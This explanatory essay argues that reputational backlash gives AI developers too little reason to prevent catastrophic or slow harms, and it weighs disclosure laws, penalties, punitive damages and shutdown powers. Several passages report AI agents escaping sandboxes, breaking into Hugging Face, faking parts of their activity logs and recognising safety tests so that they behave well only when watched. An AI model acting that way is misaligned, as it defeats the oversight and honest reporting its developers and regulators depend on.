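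A company's expected loss from backlash rises with the harm at first, levels off at the value of the company, and falls to zero if the harm kills everyone who might have sued, boycotted or reported on it. It may start to fall well before that, since people without electricity or food would have more urgent needs than suing. Tan (2025) likewise argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a liability penalty due only after an existential catastrophe is useless, because nobody would survive to collect it.

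Managers also have no record from which to estimate the reaction. A carmaker can look up how earlier recalls affected sales, but no AI company has yet caused a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is also hard to estimate from experience. Suppose twenty developers worked for five years without one, for a total of 100 company-years. By a standard statistical rule, the true risk could still be as high as 3% per company per year. If it were 1%, the developers would have had a 37% chance of going all five years without a catastrophe. The safety record of older models is also little evidence of how safe more capable ones will be.

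### What a cautious company gives up

A company that holds back also bears the cost alone, while its rivals share the benefit. Trout points out that competition pushes AI companies to fix the faults that customers meet every day, because a model that invents fewer facts will sell better. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, and a start-up that must show investors fast growth would find it hard to wait. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, though this does not establish how much safety research would be enough.

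Tan uses a mathematical model to argue that competition can cancel the fear of catastrophe altogether. Two developers race to build an AI that would give the winner a prize worth V. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each developer D. If the winner takes everything, each developer compares two outcomes:

**Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I**

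**Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D**

A catastrophe would cost a developer the same whether it or its rival deployed the AI, so that cost doesn't affect the developer's choice. The developer will deploy whenever πV (the chance that the AI is safe times the value of the prize) is greater than I (the cost of deployment), however large D (its loss in a catastrophe) is. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, deployment costs $90 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $20 trillion. Both developers will race for any prize above $100 billion, but even the winner loses money on average unless the prize is worth more than about $2.3 trillion. Tan calls the range between those two prize values the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

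A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI is 95% likely to be safe and its rival's only 90%, going first reduces its expected loss by 5% of $20 trillion, or $1 trillion. This incentive makes a developer race faster the more it fears a catastrophe.

The result assumes that the rival will deploy regardless. If one company's restraint leads others to slow down, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from being first. Real developers also do not behave quite as Tan predicts. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, which would make no sense in a strict winner-takes-all race, though neither pause lasted much more than two weeks.

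### Companies that share a reputation

Companies have a better reason to restrain their rivals if those rivals' accidents hurt them too. In *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002), King, Lenox and Barnett compared an industry's reputation to a common pasture. When outsiders can't tell companies apart, the whole industry shares the harm from one company's accident and the benefit of its care, so each company has too little reason to be careful on its own. The companies can respond by policing one another or by persuading outsiders that they are different from the rest. *Banks' Reputation Commons* likewise describes how every company in an industry can face sanctions when one badly violates people's expectations.

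A shared reputation raises the maximum loss, but not by enough to justify the 50-billion-dollar precaution. If a catastrophe would destroy five companies worth 1 trillion dollars each, the precaution would reduce their combined expected loss by 25 billion dollars. Even if they agreed to split the cost, it would take ten such companies to break even.

American nuclear power is the best example of an industry that policed itself. In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not firmly linked any deaths to it. But the backlash damaged the whole industry, and Trout recounts how the plants' owners realised they were "hostages of each other".

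Nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. An owner must belong to the institute to buy coverage from the industry's own insurer, and the inspections affect the premium. The institute once forced out an owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information about the company to the federal regulator. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

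This is good evidence that backlash against one company can make an entire industry safer, even when the accident did outsiders little harm. But the industry did not act until after the accident. American law had made nuclear operators share the cost of one another's worst accidents since 1975, yet they still had no effective system of self-regulation at the time. They also had a regulator that could revoke their licences. Fear for their reputation sometimes encouraged secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

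The chemical industry tried something similar with less success. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 to improve their poor public image (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). King and Lenox found in a 2000 study that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme had no real penalties for members who ignored it. Barnett and King later found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others, so the industry had partly repaired its reputation without reducing pollution any faster.

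AI companies share a reputation to some extent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this raised fears about AI in general. There are only a few leading developers, which should make it easier for them to police one another. But Anthropic has built its reputation on being more careful than the rest. If customers believe that, an accident at OpenAI could bring Anthropic business, and Anthropic would have less reason to prevent it. The developers have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is very far from being able to do for AI what the institute did for nuclear power.

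### Near misses as a substitute

Three Mile Island also suggests a strong defence of reputation as a safeguard. Smaller accidents with the same cause are likely to come before a catastrophe, so a company may feel the backlash before the catastrophe happens.

In the invented example, the precaution would cost the company 45 billion dollars more than it could expect to save. Suppose the company also expects three near misses over the same period, and the precaution would halve that number too. Each near miss would then have to cost the company 30 billion dollars, or 3% of its value, for the precaution to break even. In the British share-price study, reputational damage cut companies' value by about 2.3% when they had harmed customers or investors, but had no measurable effect when they had harmed outsiders. Near misses could therefore make up much of the 45 billion dollars, but only if people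 react to them about as strongly as they do to harm to customers or investors.

People often react weakly to a near miss because, by definition, it does little damage. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators stopped the leak after about twenty minutes, and nobody was hurt. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same fault could be far more serious, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, where the same kind of valve stuck open eighteen months later. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes such cases as "normalization of deviance". When nothing terrible follows a fault, people who would rather not deal with it take the lack of harm as a sign that the fault is safe to ignore.

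Some industries study near misses whether or not the public is angry about them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as part of risk management. Governments and databases still use different definitions of an AI incident, only some of which include near misses.

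Outsiders also can't react to a near miss inside a company unless they hear about it. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested or told him how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed many more incidents, but they still largely decide what the public learns.

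### Which catastrophes would give a warning

Researchers use the term "warning shot" for an AI accident that alerts people to a greater danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a summer 2026 essay that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, lists the conditions for a warning shot to work. The accident must come early enough, make a strong impression, and be sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and respond by wanting to restrain AI instead of building more.

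| Possible warning | Would people notice? | Would they blame AI? | Would they want to restrain AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on vital services | Yes, if it disrupts daily life | Probably | Doubtful, because defenders want AI too |
| Pandemic from an engineered virus | Yes | Hard to prove | Doubtful, because AI could help fight it |
| Armed robots used against people | Yes, but less if they spread gradually | They may blame the police or the manufacturer | Doubtful, because robots can spare soldiers' lives |

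Past disasters support some of these judgments. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the fuel shortages caused panic buying and the White House got involved. A 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians left little impression outside the security community. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, by the essay's figures, and governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

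The essay's sceptical argument is weakest for rogue AI agents, which it leaves to future research. The break-in at Hugging Face was sudden, public and plainly the work of AI, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. If agents gradually get better at escaping, there would probably be several such warnings before they caused a catastrophe.

An AI that can tell when people are watching might give no warning. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models "know when they're being tested". If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its developer will record fewer near misses than it should. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a visible disaster would almost certainly come from a weaker system. That is plausible, but developers build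 weaker systems first, so one of them could still give a useful warning. The danger is that developers fix only that system's fault and assume the next one is safe.

A shorter essay, *Warning shots*, replies that governments may act without a disaster. Politicians could usually wait for one because their own lives were not at risk, but an AI catastrophe might kill them too. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the American government responded by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details.

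### Staff who fear for their own lives

An AI company's owners and employees would also die in a human extinction. Their fear of that is not capped at the company's value, so it might make up for the harm that the company's accounts leave out. Employees are especially well placed to act on this fear because they see things that outsiders cannot and the company needs them.

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept a stake in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

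Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that he also said the risk from current models was low. These are personal guesses about something that has never happened, but they show that at least some senior staff are sincerely afraid. Hubinger nevertheless continued in his job.

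According to Coxon, researchers see the dangers but continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. This is close to Tan's model, in which fear of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. It also fits a letter that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, which urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). A rule that binds every company would let each slow down without falling behind.

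Coxon's posts in September reached more than 100 million views within days, and senators from both parties responded within about 48 hours. Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril", which about 1 million people saw. A similar message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, received 6.1 million views. The danger may have grown between February and September, but hardly a hundredfold. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from public anger over data centres, and from a cascade in which people come to believe a claim because they keep seeing it. A company forecasting the reaction to a warning could easily have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

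It is much less clear that the warning cost Anthropic any money. The Next Web reported that the company had not responded to the resignation, and ten weeks later investors valued it at 1.76 trillion dollars. The later fall towards 1 trillion is weak evidence of a delayed reaction, because investors had known about Coxon's warning since before the shares were listed. Share prices may be unable to reflect this danger at all, because an investor who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing by selling Anthropic's shares if the money would be worthless too.

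A reputation for safety has commercial value. According to State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and the company's warnings about AI have helped set it apart from its rivals. Anthropic told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to be safe. A company that loses good researchers to a safer rival does have a reason to improve. But a company only has to look safer than its rivals to attract researchers, and even the safest company may be dangerous. Customers are even less able to judge a company's safety, because they can tell how reliable a model is in daily use but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

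Some researchers no longer believe Anthropic passes even the easier test. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Palazzolo reports in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and that many became millionaires when it was listed. Money makes it easier to resign on principle, but employees who still hold shares lose money if a safety scandal lowers the price.

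Another drawback of resignation as a form of pressure is that if the most worried people leave, the company will make its next decision with the advice of those who worry less. Coxon left the AI industry, and on the day Anthropic's shares began trading he joined more than a hundred protesters outside its headquarters.

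## Ways to make companies count harm they would not be blamed for

Employees who resign in protest can warn the public of a danger, but they cannot make the company reduce it. Laws can do more. Disclosure rules raise the chances that people notice a harm (n) and trace it to a company (t), and heavier penalties raise the company's loss (L). Laws can also set limits measured in deaths or damage, regardless of backlash.

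### Publishing pollution figures

In 1986, two years after Bhopal, Congress required American manufacturing plants to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory, the first such record available to the public.

The first figures came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution. The reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of the release. Most of the victims were neighbours, but this loss does not necessarily contradict the finding that companies lose little reputation by harming outsiders, because investors may have expected clean-up bills or stricter rules. The average loss was also small, at about a fifth of what the incinerator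 would have cost DuPont.

Reported releases fell by about 43% in the inventory's first eleven years, by the agency's count. Other pollution laws became stricter over the same period, so the inventory may account for only part of the decline. Its effect also depends on somebody reading it. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more press coverage of their toxic emissions.

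The inventory covers only the chemicals on its list. PFOA joined the list in 2020, 36 years after DuPont had found it in its neighbours' tap water.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Better evidence that publicity changes behaviour comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules. OSHA and its state counterparts can inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year. In 2009 OSHA adopted a national policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

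OSHA's penalty cutoff for issuing press releases created a natural experiment. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to measure how other workplaces responded. After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, and fewer of their workers were injured. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

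The estimate of 210 inspections is less certain than the 73% drop in violations. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), found the same drop but equated a press release with "at least 40" inspections, which would still cost far more than the press release.

However, *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found the improvement only where unions were strong. Workers are second parties, who can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Other business partners can react too. A flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A press release about harm to a plant's neighbours might achieve much less, because publicity gives them no power over the company.

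A disclosure law could still help. In the earlier invented example, the slow, diffuse illness cost the public 100 million dollars but had an expected backlash of only 0.9 million. If the law made it certain that people would notice the illness and trace it to the company, the expected backlash would rise to about 14 million. The company would then buy the 5-million-dollar filter, although it would still count only about a seventh of the harm.

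### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines such an incident narrowly. An event counts only if someone died or was injured because a developer lost control of a model or an intruder accessed its weights, if a catastrophic risk caused actual harm, or if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

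A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That exclusion is open to argument, because the text exempts only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Some of its agents did deceive, by faking parts of their activity logs. But even on a broader reading of the law, the state would have had to decide that this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

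When a developer does report an incident, the state keeps the report out of public records. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without company names. Officials will learn about some harms, but customers and investors won't be able to punish the developer responsible. However, companies may report more frankly if they don't expect publicity.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI took in that much revenue about every 13 minutes in the third quarter.

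*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a first step that gathers evidence for better laws. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. In November a group of experts advised California to widen its reporting rules, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature has not yet acted on the advice.

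The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But its evaluation unit started with only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

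The threat of a large fine may already encourage companies to report more than they must. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI sent to the Commission, though the Act may not have required it. OpenAI may also have wanted to look cooperative, so this one report is weak evidence that fines have this effect.

### Protection for employees who report a danger

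Reporting duties rely on a company to admit what went wrong, so SB 53 also protects some employees who speak up. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

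These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who noticed an agent escaping would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations. The list of people an employee may safely tell doesn't include journalists.

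The new protection also does little for anyone who discovers a slow or diffuse harm. A researcher who found that a chatbot was making teenagers depressed would not be reporting a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

### Heavier penalties when the victims are outsiders

Even if everyone knows about a harm, the company may lose less than the public does. Armour and colleagues conclude from their share-price study, in which only harm to customers and investors damaged companies' reputations, that penalties should be "much greater" when the victims are third parties. In a standard economic model of deterrence, the right penalty is:

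**Legal penalty = harm ÷ chance of being caught − reputational loss**

Setting the total penalty at the harm divided by the chance of being caught makes up for the times the company is not caught. The law then has to impose whatever part of that penalty the company does not already bear through damage to its reputation.

| Invented figures, $ million | Customers harmed | Outsiders harmed | Outsiders harmed, hard to trace |
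|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of being caught | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Total loss needed to deter | 200 | 200 | 1,667 |
| Reputational loss if caught | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| **Legal penalty needed** | **50** | **200** | **1,667** |

The company would have to pay nearly 17 times the damage for the harm that is hard to trace. A penalty that came fifteen years later would have to be about $7 billion to deter a company that discounts at 10% a year. Few courts would impose such a penalty, and many companies could not pay it.

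Armour and colleagues note that after their study period ended in 2011, regulators imposed much larger fines on banks for manipulating LIBOR (a benchmark interest rate) and currency markets. These fines show that regulators can raise penalties for harming third parties, but not that higher penalties reduced the harm. The share-price evidence is also too imprecise to show how much higher the penalties should be.

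Heavier penalties could also give companies a reason to study their products, because failing to look for harms would cost them more. This works only if courts do not also raise what companies pay for harms they disclose voluntarily.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No penalty after a catastrophe can exceed what the company is worth. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for catastrophic risk earlier, while they still have the money. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, and the same failure could have caused a catastrophe, Weil would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk.

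A simple version of the calculation is:

**Damages per near miss = chance of catastrophe × harm the company could not pay for ÷ expected number of near misses**

The hypothetical company described earlier is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. It could not pay for $19 trillion of that harm, so the expected unpaid harm is $190 billion. If the company expects three near misses, the damages for each should be about $63 billion.

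The $50 billion precaution would halve both the chance of a catastrophe and the number of near misses. Without punitive damages, it would save the company only $5 billion. With them, it would save another $95 billion, for a total of $100 billion, which equals the benefit to the public.

But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert put it at 0.1% and another at 10%, the damages would be about $6 billion or $630 billion. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If the victim of a near miss had lost $10 million, damages of $63 billion would be 6,300 times the loss. A legislature could set a penalty in advance, but the penalty might also face a constitutional challenge.

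The proposal also depends on somebody suffering a loss and suing. Hugging Face could sue over a break-in, but when the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, nobody was hurt and so nobody had an injury to sue over. A company that faced a 63-billion-dollar bill for each near miss would also have a strong reason to hide them. Aviation investigators learn about near misses partly by promising not to assign blame. A government that wanted both punitive damages and frank reports would need some other way to discover incidents, such as inspectors with access to the company's logs.

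Weil's approach is most useful when the same precautions prevent both small accidents and catastrophes, but it would do little about dangers that come without warning.

### Limits set in deaths and damage

SB 53 also measures harm without reference to what the company might lose. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition counts customers and other victims equally. Under AGORA's text of the law, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, so the law excludes the loss that event studies measure.

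OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework set a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Developers need to act before such harm occurs, so they test whether a model has abilities that could lead to it. Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments explains that the company's compliance framework for SB 53 uses tiers of capability for each type of risk.

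Such limits exclude almost all slow harms. PFOA made DuPont's neighbours ill over decades, but no single incident injured 50 people. A gradual loss of skill among doctors would not count either. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so an equally dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside it. A state department must recommend each year whether to update that definition.

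### Who can stop a release

A threshold changes little unless someone can halt a release when a model crosses it. Suppose a safety team finds that a new model could help a terrorist kill more than 50 people. The company's framework says it should not release the model, but the chief executive expects it to earn 100 million dollars a week. Under SB 53, the company could be fined up to 1 million dollars for breaking its framework, which the model would earn in less than two hours. The chief executive's main reason to respect the threshold would then be fear of bad publicity, the proxy for harm that the threshold was meant to replace.

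Companies also write these frameworks themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, but they can change it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, KQED reports. Internal limits do sometimes hold, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI was also free to release the model.

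An outside authority could act independently of the company's judgement. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The experts who advised the state in November 2026 recommended testing models independently throughout their development and giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

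Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also argues that governments should have the legal authority to block dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Such a rule would bind Anthropic's rivals too, as would the mandatory checks that Anthropic later asked for.

A power to halt models has its own dangers. Officials also have reputations to protect, so they might block too much. The public would blame them for a catastrophe they had allowed, but would probably never know about a medicine that arrived late because they had blocked a model. A government could also use the power against a company it disliked. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons makes that easy to imagine. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would reduce both dangers, but an appeal could also delay an urgent shutdown.

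### Statements and duties to the public

Chakravorti's proposed Public Risk Statement would cover some of the slow harms that SB 53 leaves out. On the loss of professional skills, for example, Anthropic would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An outsider could check these answers against what happens in a hospital that uses Claude, which they couldn't do with a general warning that people may rely on AI too much. But the statement would be voluntary, and a company writing its own could leave out whatever it had chosen not to study.

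Chakravorti bases the idea on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation.

The duty to balance those people's interests against shareholders' is hard to enforce. In a listed company, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or shares worth at least $2 million, can sue to enforce it. People the company has injured cannot sue on that basis unless they also own enough shares. Directors generally meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some reasonable person could approve. The status allows directors to put the public ahead of profit and protects them if they do, but it hardly ever forces them to.

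Even people who want companies to assess harm more widely often appeal to self-interest. Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* introduces a voluntary framework that covers harm to people and society, and recommends it to companies as a way to manage liability, build trust and compete better. That may well persuade more executives than an appeal to conscience, but it gives them no reason to act on a harm that doesn't threaten the company's liability, trust or competitiveness.

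### Why reputation is still worth keeping

Legislators have to foresee a harm, at least roughly, before they can write a rule about it. The Toxics Release Inventory left out PFOA for over three decades, and SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. People can get angry about a harm that no rule covers. OpenAI tightened its controls after the break-in, although SB 53 had not required it to report the incident.

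Companies can also game direct measures of harm. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers had found the problem by testing cars on ordinary roads. An AI model that recognises a safety test could mislead regulators in a similar way, even if its developer did not intend it to. A company that fears a scandal has some reason to care how its product behaves outside the test.

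Reputation can also help produce better rules. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen (2026) reports that the company asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in became public. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.
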